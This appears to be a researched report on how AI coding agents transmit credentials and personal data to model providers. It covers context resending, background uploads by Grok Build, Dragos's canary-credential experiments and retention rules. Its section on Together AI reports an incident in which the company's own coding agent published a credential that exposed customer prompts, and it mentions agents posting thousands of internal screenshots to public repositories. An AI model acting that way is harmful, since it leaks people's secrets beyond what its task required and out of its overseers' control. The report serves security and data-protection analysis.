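# Who is accountable when an AI agent sends secrets to a model provider

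## What does an agent send from the user's machine, and who receives it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using tools, for example to read files, run commands or call web services. The best-documented agents are coding agents, like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, though an agent that answers someone's email works in much the same way. The agent software runs on the user's computer, but the model usually runs on the servers of another company, the model provider, so the agent must send the provider any data the model works on.

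An agent's ordinary work sends a steady flow of text from one organisation to another, and some of that text can be secret. It may contain a credential (a password, access key or token that lets its holder into a system), other people's personal data, or a firm's confidential plans. This can happen without an attacker or a malfunction, and often nobody decided to send the secret in particular. Data protection law, the providers' policies on keeping and reusing data, and contracts all affect who is accountable for the disclosure, and applying them requires knowing who sent what, to whom, and on whose behalf.

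### The payment test

Suppose a developer at a firm asks a coding agent to fix a failing payment test, in one sentence that mentions no files. The agent reads the test and then the settings file that the test loads, a .env file, where programmers by convention keep values that should stay out of the code. The file holds a database password and a payment key, which gives access to the firm's account at a payment company. The test also uses an export from the customer database, so the agent opens that too, and it contains 500 customers' records. The agent corrects the fault, and the test passes.

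By then the key, the password and all 500 records have gone to the model provider. In the simplest case, the firm has a business account under the provider's commercial terms, the developer works under that account, and the provider also makes the agent software.

### The working loop

The model sits on a server and cannot open a file on the developer's laptop. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. It can only produce text, and one form that text can take is a structured call for a tool, with the tool's name and its arguments. The agent software does the rest:

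1. The software takes the developer's request, adds other text to it, and sends the whole to the provider.
2. The model's answer is a call for a tool, in this case a command that prints the contents of .env.
3. The software runs the command on the developer's machine. At this point nothing secret has left.
4. The software adds the output, which is the entire file, to the end of the working text.
5. The software sends the working text to the provider so that the model can produce the next step.

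The agent then repeats the process from step 2 until the model's answer contains no tool call. The disclosure happens at step 5, which is the normal way for a file's contents to reach the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a harmless case through the same sequence, in which a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, the model answers with a command that prints the file, and Codex appends the printed text to the next request. The sequence would be the same for a .env file. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex has rules for when to ask the user's permission, but the user is approving the running of a command, and once it has run, its output goes into the next request automatically.

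An agent sends some text from the user's machine before it opens a file. The first request in Codex includes the user's standing instructions, the name of the current folder and the type of command shell. In Bolin's example, the folder's path contains his user name. Claude Code adds the project's notes file, its own saved notes from earlier sessions, and a snapshot of the project's current branch and recent changes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

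### One read, many transmissions

Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* calls the company's interface "stateless". The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the user's software always sends the full conversation. Each new request from Claude Code therefore repeats every earlier message and tool result.

Suppose the payment test takes 40 requests, and the model answers request 3 with a call to read .env. The agent then sends the file's contents in every request from 4 to 40, so one read leads to 37 transmissions. In general, an agent that reads a file in answer to request *k* of an *N*-request session sends its contents *N* − *k* times. If the agent opens the customer export in answer to request 5, it sends each of the 500 records 35 times.

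The total amount of text sent grows with the square of the session's length, as Bolin acknowledges for Codex. If each step adds about the same amount of text, *s*, then request *n* carries *n* × *s*, and a session of *N* requests sends *s* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2. For 40 requests that is 820*s*, about twenty times the 40*s* of new text.

Deleting a secret from a file after Claude Code has read it doesn't remove the secret from the conversation. Anthropic explains that the earlier version of the file stays there, and the software appends a notice that the file has changed. Resuming an old session sends the whole conversation again. Forking a session copies its history, including any secrets, into the new branch, whereas an ordinary helper agent starts its own conversation.

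Thirty-seven copies give one recipient no more information than one, but the number of copies matters if something changes partway through. If the developer switches to another company's model at request 30 and the software passes the conversation along, that company receives a .env file the agent read 27 requests earlier. A log that begins at request 20 still contains the password, and deleting the record of one request leaves the password in the others.

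Three engineering techniques affect what the agent sends or what the provider keeps. The most common is prompt caching. When the beginning of a request exactly matches one that the provider processed recently, the provider reuses the earlier computation and charges roughly a tenth of the normal price for that part. Claude Code still sends the full text every time, so caching lowers the cost of the 37 transmissions but not their number. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company keeps numerical representations that the model computes from the text, along with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the text, in memory for five minutes or an hour. It does not store the prompt itself in the cache. Each request that uses the cache restarts the five-minute or one-hour period.

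Another technique, "compaction", replaces the conversation with a summary once it grows too long, which may or may not remove the secret. To get the summary, Claude Code first sends one more request containing the full history. After that, it sends the password only if the summary repeats it. The summary might repeat it, because the default instructions in Anthropic's developer kit ask for a summary that keeps technical constraints and "domain-specific details that aren't obvious". Codex's newer form of compaction returns an encrypted item that the user's software passes back in later requests, so the firm can't read it to check whether it still contains the password.

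With context editing, the provider removes old tool results from the working text. By default, it does this once the text passes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and keeps the three most recent results. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the removal happens on the server, while the user's software keeps and manages the complete history. The provider therefore still receives the .env file, even after the file is removed from what the model processes.

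Server-side sessions do cut the number of transmissions, because the server keeps the earlier text in memory and the software on the user's machine sends only what is new. In January 2026 Codex was still resending everything, partly so that OpenAI would not have to store conversations. By April, according to *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026), most Codex traffic had moved to a connection that stays open and works this way. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same arrangement. In a test of ten task runs published by the software news site InfoQ, by the ninth turn the older method was sending nearly ten times as much data per request as the new one.

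In such a session, .env crosses the network once, in request 4, but it remains in the working text for all 37 requests because the provider's server supplies it each time. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, if the connection breaks and the customer has storage on, the server may reload the conversation from a saved copy. With storage off, there is no saved copy, so the user's software has to send the full text again. One read of .env can therefore lead to anywhere from one transmission to 37 or more, and the number of transmissions doesn't determine how long the provider keeps a copy.

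### Three routes off the machine

Everything so far concerns model traffic, the requests that carry the working text to the model. An agent that uses a remote model can't work without this traffic. Data can also leave the machine by two other routes, which an organisation will miss if it checks only its contract with the model provider.

Background uploads are data that the agent software sends to its maker separately from model traffic. Anthropic's *Data usage* lists several for Claude Code. Usage metrics contain no code or file paths. Error reports go to Sentry, an outside company. If the user runs the feedback command, the software sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. If the user agrees after a survey to share a session, the software removes keys and tokens that match known patterns, then uploads file contents otherwise unchanged. In the payment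 test, that filter would probably catch a payment key in a standard format, but it would not protect the 500 customers' data.

Users can switch these uploads off, and metrics and error reports are normally off by default when the model runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Even there, Claude Code sends a site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check before fetching a web page, unless someone has disabled the check. How much else an agent uploads depends on its maker. In July 2026, a pseudonymous researcher found that xAI's Grok Build CLI sent a .env file both in model traffic and in a separate upload to storage (cereblab, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026).

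The remaining route is the agent's own calls to other services during a task. It can run a command that contacts a website, or use a plug-in. Many plug-ins use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting outside tools to an agent. The agent can also send its work to a second model provider for another opinion. If it sends the payment code to another company's model for review, and includes .env so that the reviewer has the settings, that company also receives the secrets, and the firm may have no contract with it. The limits that agent software places on its tools do not always cover these calls. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex (the restrictions on files and network access) covers only the command tool that Codex itself supplies, and MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

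Some of these calls never pass through the user's network. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and a code-execution tool on its own servers, and one request from the user's machine can trigger several searches. The firm's firewall can inspect only the model traffic.

Some calls that carry a secret are legitimate. The payment test, for example, may send the payment key to the payment company, which is what the key is for. The problem starts when the key's value enters the working text, which is often avoidable. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) describes letting agents use his private keys and email password through a password vault, generally without the agents seeing the values. With the same setup, the payment test would get the key from a program on the developer's machine when it runs, and the model traffic would contain only the command. If the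 agent instead reads .env as text, the key's value enters the model traffic.

### The parties

Eight parties can have a stake in the payment test. The reseller and the cloud host appear only in some set-ups.

| Party | In the payment test | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The developer | The agent's answers and a view of its steps |
| Employer | The firm, which holds the customer records and the business account | Whatever the developer or the software reports |
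| Maker of the agent software | The model provider, in the simplest version | Background uploads; model traffic only if it also runs or relays the model |
| Model provider | The company whose servers run the model | All model traffic |
| Reseller | A service that passes requests on to one of several model providers | All model traffic that goes through it |
| Cloud host | A company that runs another company's model on its own infrastructure | Model traffic, in the model provider's place |
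| People the data describe | The 500 customers | Nothing, unless someone tells them |
| Issuer of the credential | The payment company for the key; the firm itself for the database password | Any call that presents the credential |

One company can hold several of these positions, and changing a setting can change who holds which. Claude Code on an ordinary Anthropic account sends its model traffic to Anthropic, which is then both maker and model provider. If the same program runs on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, it gets its answers from Amazon's infrastructure. On Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, the servers may be Microsoft's or Anthropic's, depending on the hosting option the customer picked. The developer's screen may look much the same in each case.

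With Cline, another coding agent, the agent's maker and the model provider can be different companies. Users choose a provider, and their prompts go to that company. Cline's telemetry excludes prompts unless the user picks one of Cline's own model services, in which case Cline receives them in order to run the model. A proxy may also sit between the agent and the provider. Not Diamond's *Data Dictionary* describes one that chooses a model for each request. Raw requests pass through it, but it collects their contents only if an administrator has turned that on. A firm using such a service needs to know both what passes through it and what it keeps. Because each request may repeat the whole conversation, a reseller that spreads one session across several model providers could send the .env file to all of them.

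The table deliberately omits the agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), treats agents as a means of processing personal data, like any other system an organisation might use. It does not cover private, domestic use. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. The new risks it lists include unclear responsibilities along the supply chain and the processing of more personal information than a task requires. The payment test has both problems, and fixing it should not have required data on 500 real customers.

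### The legal vocabulary

The main statute here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, of which the UK has its own version. It governs the processing of personal data, which means nearly any handling of information about an identifiable person, and assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process the data. Two organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. These definitions follow the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, which adds that the contract doesn't necessarily settle who has which role, because real influence over the processing counts. When one organisation acts as another's processor, the GDPR requires them to have a data processing agreement, a contract that sets out what the processor may do with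 the data.

Retention is how long the provider keeps prompts and answers. For example, Anthropic keeps them for 30 days for Claude Code under its standard commercial terms. Some customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after handling a request, with stated exceptions. Training use means the provider uses customers' text to develop later models, which matters because a model can sometimes reproduce what it was trained on.

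In the payment test, the firm is the controller of its customers' records because it decided why it held them, and its developer started the agent. It is harder to say whether the provider is only the firm's processor. The payment key and the database password describe no person, so the terms "controller" and "processor" don't fit them, even though a stranger could use them faster than anything else in the leak.

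## What have tests and incidents shown about where secrets go?

Outsiders have trouble measuring how often agents send secrets to model providers, because the requests are encrypted and only the makers of agent software and the model providers can count them. Researchers can more easily count the credentials in public code, which gives a rough idea of how many an agent could reach.

### Credentials in public code

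GitGuardian, which makes software for detecting leaked credentials, found 23.8 million credentials in the changes that programmers made public during 2024 on GitHub, the main site for publishing code. That was 25% more than the year before. About 3.2 million of the 69.6 million public projects it scanned (4.61%) contained at least one credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites these figures cautiously because vendors' literature often mixes up incident disclosures, vendors' own measurements and peer-reviewed research. It concludes from them only that people who build agents work amid a large supply of already exposed credentials.

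A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found 28.65 million newly leaked credentials on public GitHub in 2025, and the number belonging to AI services rose by 81%. It also found 24,008 credentials in configuration files for MCP plug-ins, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. A separate analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers (the programs that offer these plug-ins) found that 88% need a credential. About 53% rely on a fixed key or a personal token, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited, expiring permissions. A fixed key works for whoever holds it until somebody replaces it, so a thief may still be able to use it months after an agent reads it.

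None of this shows how often agents transmit credentials, and the counts could be too low or too high. Programmers by convention keep .env files out of what they publish, so a scan of public projects misses the kind of file that the agent opened in the payment test. But many of the credentials that the scans do find may never have been exposed to an agent.

Claude Code asks for the user's approval before it runs certain commands, and if the user answers "don't ask again", it saves the approval. If the command contains a password, the saved approval can include it too, and the password becomes public when the developer publishes the project with that record inside. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets leaked this way in 1,994 public projects, according to *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026). They included database passwords, access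 keys and credentials for logging in to remote machines.

Since the model writes these commands, a password in a saved command passed through the model provider's servers before it reached GitHub, unless a user typed the approval in by hand. Apiiro was looking for public leaks, but its figure of 2,539 secrets is also a rough minimum for the number of credentials that reached a model provider. Nobody knows how many sessions produced those secrets, or how many other sessions sent a password to the provider and left no public trace.

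### What Grok Build uploaded

Watching one agent's traffic directly gives firmer evidence, at the cost of covering only one agent. The pseudonymous researcher cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of xAI's Grok Build in July 2026, on a Mac, with an ordinary consumer login. (By early December 2026 xAI's owner, SpaceX, had given the name Grok Build to Cursor, a coding tool it had bought, as DevOps.com reported. That is a different product from the one in this test.)

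cereblab used an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the agent software and the internet, decrypts each request, records it, and passes it on. This works only if the agent software trusts the proxy, so cereblab added the proxy's certificate to the Mac's list of trusted certificates, and Grok Build accepted it. Each file in the throwaway test project contained a unique marker, so that a marker in a recorded request would identify the file that had left the machine. The .env file held a made-up access key and database password.

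When Grok Build read the .env file, both lines appeared unmasked in a 48-kilobyte request to the model. They also appeared unmasked in a session archive that the software uploaded to storage.

An agent can hardly work on a file without sending it to the model. To test whether Grok Build also sent files it had not opened, cereblab told it to answer "OK" and read no files, with a marked file in the project. The marker did not appear in any of the recorded model requests. In its model traffic, then, Grok Build worked like the agents described earlier, and the .env file was sent because the agent had opened it.

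The uploads to storage included files the agent had not opened. On a real project of 47 files, cereblab again told the agent not to open anything, and the agent complied, but the software still uploaded the entire project as a git bundle. (Git is the system most programmers use to track changes, and a bundle packs a project's tracked files and their history into one file.) cereblab unpacked the recorded bundle and found the marked file inside, word for word. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

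To test how much the program would upload, cereblab ran it on a 12 GB project of random data. Model traffic came to 192 KB over five requests, while uploads to storage came to 5.10 GiB, about 28,000 times as much, in 73 chunks of roughly 75 MB and a few smaller pieces. The full upload would have been larger, because chunks were still going out when cereblab stopped recording. Most of the chunks were sent after xAI's server first refused a model request because the free quota had run out. The software evidently didn't need the upload to get answers from the model.

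xAI offered a setting called "Improve the model". With that setting turned off, the software still uploaded the whole project, and xAI's server still told the program that uploads were enabled. cereblab takes the setting to control whether xAI may train on the data, which is a separate matter from whether the data leave the machine. A user who turned it off to keep code private would have gained very little by it.

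In the payment test, what such an upload exposed would depend on what the firm keeps in git. Most firms keep .env files out of git, but cereblab's were in it, so cereblab's test doesn't settle whether the project upload would include one that git ignores. Once the agent had read the file, the session archive would contain it anyway. The bundle would also include the git history, so it would still contain a password or customer export that somebody had committed and later deleted, even if no agent ever opened it.

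cereblab's list of what the analysis did not prove is longer than most. It includes these gaps:

- The test measured transmission and storage, and can't show whether xAI trained on the data.
- The made-up credentials did not look like real keys, so the software might have a filter that catches, say, a payment key in a standard format.
- cereblab kept the full log only for the 12 GB run. The results for three smaller sizes rest on what the researcher saw at the time.
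- The researcher found no description of the uploads in the install script or the quick-start guide, but did not search all of xAI's documentation.
- Some account type or setting that cereblab didn't try might switch the uploads off.

An earlier draft also wrongly concluded that the large uploads failed and never left the machine. The measurement had followed a single process and missed a separate one that did the uploading. A firm that checks its own agents could easily make the same mistake, because it expects to see model traffic.

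By 14 July xAI had switched off the project uploads through a change on its own servers and added a privacy command for users. cereblab tested the command and found that it changes how long xAI keeps data but not what the program sends. Elon Musk publicly promised that xAI would delete everything it had already uploaded. When cereblab updated the analysis that day, nobody had confirmed that the deletion was complete, and users cannot check this from outside. xAI could stop the uploads without users installing anything, but this also means that what an agent sends can change without any change on the user's machine.

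In this case, the model read no files, as instructed, but a person at xAI had written or approved code that copied the whole project. The upload therefore can't be explained by the agent deciding to read the files.

### Two million marked prompts

A proxy on the user's machine can show what reaches a provider's server, but not what happens to it afterwards. To find out, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, sent out secrets and waited for somebody to use them. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

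From July to November 2026, the Dragos team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing canary credentials, which are planted to reveal a leak when anyone tries to use them. Some were genuine access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, linked to empty accounts that logged everything. Others were passwords for remote login, unique web addresses and links to private code, according to iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026), a Polish report. Each secret went to one provider in one request and existed nowhere else, so if somebody used it, Dragos could look up the exact prompt, model, reseller and privacy setting.

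Dragos could trace its leaks only because it had built secrets that leave a single trail. The firm in the payment test could not do the same. Its payment key is in .env, probably on several developers' laptops, and in up to 37 requests to the provider. If a stranger used the key next month, the firm would know that it had leaked but could not tell which copy the stranger had found.

Dragos also mapped the companies that a prompt passes through. Prompts travel encrypted, but each company along the way has to decrypt them to handle them, so each can read the whole text. Moore describes the mapping technique as "something like traceroute for AI inference", after a standard tool that lists the machines between two points on the internet. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. The team also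 sent slightly broken requests. Each reseller wraps the error message it gets from the company behind it, so the layers of the final message show the chain of companies. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that the team traced about two thousand routes this way. Several hundred of them included a system that Dragos could not identify. A customer whose requests took one of those routes could not have listed all the companies that received its data.

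Attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys, all from one provider and from a few short periods in late October. Within those periods, the attacker got every request Dragos sent, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the provider. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation of the pattern, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

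In some cases the thieves tried a key within hours, then listed the account's storage, searched its password managers, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and tried to create their own users so they could return. They used the keys to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because keys sent to each turned up on the same rented server.

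Some of the stolen requests had a flag asking for zero data retention. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The canaries don't show how the attacker got these requests. The provider may have stored nothing, as promised, while the attacker copied the requests as they passed through. Or the provider may have stored them despite the flag, and the attacker found the store. The customer loses the same key and the provider has failed at security either way, but in the second case the provider also broke its promise.

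A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is an average of about one in ten thousand, but the risk was close to certain at one provider in certain hours and close to zero at most other times and places. Long agent sessions increase the risk. Suppose a reseller picks a provider at random for each request, and one request in a hundred goes to a compromised one. A chat user who sends a password once has a 1% chance of exposing it. In the payment test, 37 requests contain the .env file, so the chance that at least one reaches the compromised provider is 1 − 0.99³⁷, or about 31%. Keeping the whole session with one provider would reduce the chance to 1%.

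On an open marketplace for model access that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers listed models at the lowest price, turned on logging, and collected the prompts they received. Dragos saw individuals on what looked like home internet connections open the planted links and guess at login pages by hand. One person, using a Mac on a home connection in France, tried to log in with full administrator rights by typing in the passwords from two prompts. Dragos also found a reseller that was forwarding part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers. The operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

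A firm can therefore end up using such a seller without choosing it. For example, a developer picks a reseller with a decent reputation, the reseller forwards some requests to save money, and the database password goes to a seller nobody at the firm has heard of. KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), a German report, says that, according to Dragos, some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

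A system belonging to a Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts that asked for no data collection or zero data retention, so asking made no visible difference. The visits usually came two or three days after the prompt, according to iMagazine, and later somebody using a different cloud service tried to copy the private code that the prompts linked to. Dragos did not name the lab, but iMagazine reports that OpenRouter, a large reseller of model access, identified the models as MiniMax's.

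Prompts that Dragos sent to American hosting companies offering the same models set off the same visits. A customer who chose an American host to keep code out of China would have been mistaken about where it went. Novita, one of the hosts that OpenRouter pointed to, has said that a routing error sent some MiniMax requests on to MiniMax's own service, and that third parties may have read or stored them. The error would explain how the prompts reached MiniMax, but not why a system at the other end opened the links inside them.

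A visit to a link is weaker evidence than an attempt to log in with a stolen key, because automated systems sometimes open links for harmless reasons, such as checking for malicious pages. But a visit two days later can't have been part of answering the request, and the system must have kept at least the link to make it. In one incident, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The people in the chat may well have been looking into Dragos's complaint to the provider, but Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so they could have found the rest only in a stored copy.

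OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), a notice of 22 November, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model), some of them as a precaution. The company had also notified all customers who might be affected, and it stressed that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It plans to adapt Dragos's method into continuous tests, and endpoints must pass a check before they regain zero-retention status. 杨's *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (2026) reports that OpenRouter will also check whether providers forward requests to third parties. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos has not named the three providers where it found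 break-ins, and neither company has said whether they are the same three.

Until November, a customer who filtered OpenRouter for zero retention could get those 125 endpoints. Dragos's canaries gave OpenRouter evidence that some of them were not operating as promised, which the promises alone could not have revealed.

Phala, another hosting company, has confirmed a different kind of exposure, in which an attacker took over one of its servers and could read requests while the server was processing them. The server was running without the full set of protections. KIberblick reports that the affected requests went through OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model between 21 October and 8 November. Deleting each prompt immediately after answering it would not have prevented this exposure or the front-door theft.

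### What the canaries can't detect

The findings cover companies that host models developed by others, resellers that choose among those hosts, open marketplaces, and one lab's own service. In the simplest version of the payment test, the firm is outside this part of the market, and its requests pass through no reseller or marketplace seller. Dragos's results on break-ins and resellers therefore don't measure its risk. They also don't measure the risk for a firm that reaches a model through one of the big cloud hosts.

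That is only limited comfort, because without figures for how many prompts went to each service, we can't conclude much about a provider from the absence of a reported theft there. According to KIberblick, one large American company did open a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service, which suggests at least that the link was still stored somewhere.

Canaries also raise an alarm only when someone tries to use the key. No alarm goes off if a provider stores a prompt for five years, lets an employee read it or trains a model on it. The experiment could catch thieves and careless scrapers, but not a provider that quietly kept prompts longer than it had promised.

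There is even less evidence about personal data. The issuer of a credential sees each attempt to use it, which is why Dragos could use one as an alarm. If an attacker had copied the payment test's requests, the payment company might have noticed strange activity on the key within hours, but no system would have registered that a stranger had read the 500 customers' records in the same stolen text.

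Dragos itself put the secrets into the prompts, so the experiment measures what happens to a secret after an agent sends it, but not how often agents send one.

According to Moore, running a model on one's own servers is the only way to keep full control, though many firms can't afford it. The next best choice is a direct contract with a single provider, so that one agreement and one privacy policy cover the whole path. For firms that stay with a reseller, Dragos recommends manually choosing the provider behind it and checking that the privacy settings change where requests go.

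### The theft at Together AI

Two days after Moore's post, Together AI, a company that hosts models developed by others, told its customers that it had lost some of the prompts they sent to its shared service in June and July (*Security event*, 2026). This time the provider's own coding agent caused the loss.

Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, and says it was authorised to do so. It kept them in a private store on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The samples came mainly from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July, and from requests to three models. A coding agent working on one of the company's public projects published a credential that opened the store. According to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), automated scanning detected the credential and the company withdrew the agent's change, but an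 intruder had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples.

The intruder then searched the samples for credentials to other services and tested whether they worked. Five of the credentials tested were Dragos canaries. Dragos had sent them to Together AI in ordinary prompts, which ended up in the sample store along with everyone else's.

A customer's password could thus pass from the customer's machine to Together AI, then into a test sample, then into a store on another company's site, and finally to a thief. An agent's mistake made the last step possible, and the customer knew of the first step at most. Agents have made comparable mistakes elsewhere, such as posting over 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub projects (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). The Together AI case is worse because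 the exposed secret gave access to other people's secrets.

Retention mattered here, unlike in the front-door theft, because the intruder took stored copies, in some cases probably days or weeks after the requests. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts. Existing customers apparently have to switch it on themselves, which the company advises for those with sensitive prompts. The company has also moved to credentials that have narrower permissions or expire sooner, started checking every proposed code change for credentials, and tightened its rules for coding agents.

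Together AI hired outside investigators and is working with the police. It understands that the intruder has deleted the samples, and says it has no reason to believe that the intruder passed them on. Customers can't verify either point, and the company can't fully know what the intruder did with a copy. The notice left open whether the intruder had found any real credentials in the samples, and the company was still reviewing whether they contained sensitive personal information. The five canaries are the only stolen secrets whose complete history is known, because Dragos made them for that purpose.

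## How long may a provider keep the data, and may it train on it?

The intruder at Together AI could steal customers' prompts because the company had kept samples of them. The data a thief can steal from a provider depends on what the provider stores and for how long, which depends mostly on the customer's account. Permission to train on the data is separate from permission to store it. With business accounts, the provider usually keeps prompts for a month and never trains on them.

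### Rules for each kind of account

Under the rules in force on 23 November 2026, OpenAI trains on data sent through its API (the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models) only if the customer opts in. By default, it keeps prompts and answers in abuse monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its usage policies, and deletes them within 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

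Some features also store text to work. OpenAI calls this application state, and it has its own time limits. The Responses API, the interface that Codex uses, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the request turns storage off. Uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. If the agent in the payment test uploads the customer export as a file so that the model can search it, the 500 records stay at OpenAI until somebody deletes them. Probably nobody will think to do so, since nobody at the firm chose to upload the file.

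Anthropic's standard retention period for business use of Claude Code is also 30 days. The company wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026) that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will.

Consumers don't get that promise, but OpenAI lets them choose whether their data trains its models. Its zero-retention controls don't cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, from August 2026. Anthropic also retains prompts and answers from its consumer plans, including those from Claude Code.

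According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Code has no retention rule of its own. When a firm uses Anthropic's API, Claude Code follows the settings of the firm's workspace (a division of its account). When the firm uses Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, it follows the settings there, and the stored text stays with Amazon or Google. If a developer signs in with a personal subscription, the .env file still goes to Anthropic, but under different rules.

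Under its 2025 terms for the Gemini API, Google used prompts from unpaid accounts to improve its products. Human reviewers could read these prompts, and Google told users not to submit confidential or personal information. Google did not use prompts from paid accounts this way, though it logged them for a limited time to detect abuse. It applied the paid rules to everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google could therefore reuse the contents of a .env file sent by an agent on a free key if the developer was in New York, but not if the developer was in Paris.

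The settings cereblab tried in xAI's Grok Build did not change what left the machine. A reseller adds its own rules to those of every host behind it, and the Dragos canaries showed that some hosts ignored a request for zero retention. Some products built on Claude can pass zero retention on to their business customers, who then rely on a contract between the product's maker and Anthropic.

### What zero data retention leaves in place

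Customers have to apply for zero data retention, and OpenAI requires prior approval. OpenAI then leaves an approved customer's content out of its abuse monitoring logs and treats storage as turned off for every request to its main text interfaces, even if the software asked for storage.

OpenAI also offers a weaker control, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps content out of the same logs, so an administrator could easily mistake it for the stronger one. But it doesn't turn off response storage. If a firm with this control leaves the storage setting unchanged, OpenAI still keeps its responses for 30 days.

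Several things survive even full zero retention at OpenAI:

- **Stored state.** Files, saved conversations, search indexes and some other features don't qualify. OpenAI may store their contents even when the customer has zero retention.
- **Short-lived copies.** Prompt caching can keep encrypted numerical data computed from the text on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours. Requests that run in the background leave response data on disk for about ten minutes.
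- **Flagged images.** OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material. It keeps an image that its classifier flags for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.
- **Other companies' copies.** Data that the agent sends to an MCP server or another outside service falls under that service's retention policy.
- **Exclusion of a model.** OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, it may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

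Of these, Safety Retention matters most for .env files because it can apply to ordinary text. OpenAI limits it to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and gives the customer advance notice.

Courts can also stop a provider from deleting data. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, including chats from people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025. A password that someone pasted into ChatGPT in May and deleted the same day could still have been on OpenAI's servers that autumn.

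OpenAI said publicly that the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero retention. It did not affect API customers with zero retention or ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. Zero retention protected customers from this order because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve. The 30-day limit did not, because it is only the provider's default, which a court can override.

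### June 2026: Anthropic requires retention

Until June 2026, a business with zero retention at Anthropic could expect it to apply to new models too. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days for its Covered Models, those it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. At first these were Claude Fable 5, which any customer could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both, most recently on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

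The rule applied wherever a customer reached these models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and existing zero-retention arrangements didn't exempt anyone. Anthropic does not offer zero retention in any workspace that can reach a Covered Model, so customers could keep it for older models only by separating them from the Covered Models. On Microsoft's Foundry, a customer with zero retention had to open a separate subscription. In the payment test, retention therefore depends on which workspace the developer's agent runs in. If an administrator has turned on retention there so that one team can try Fable, Anthropic apparently keeps the .env file for 30 days even if this developer uses an older model.

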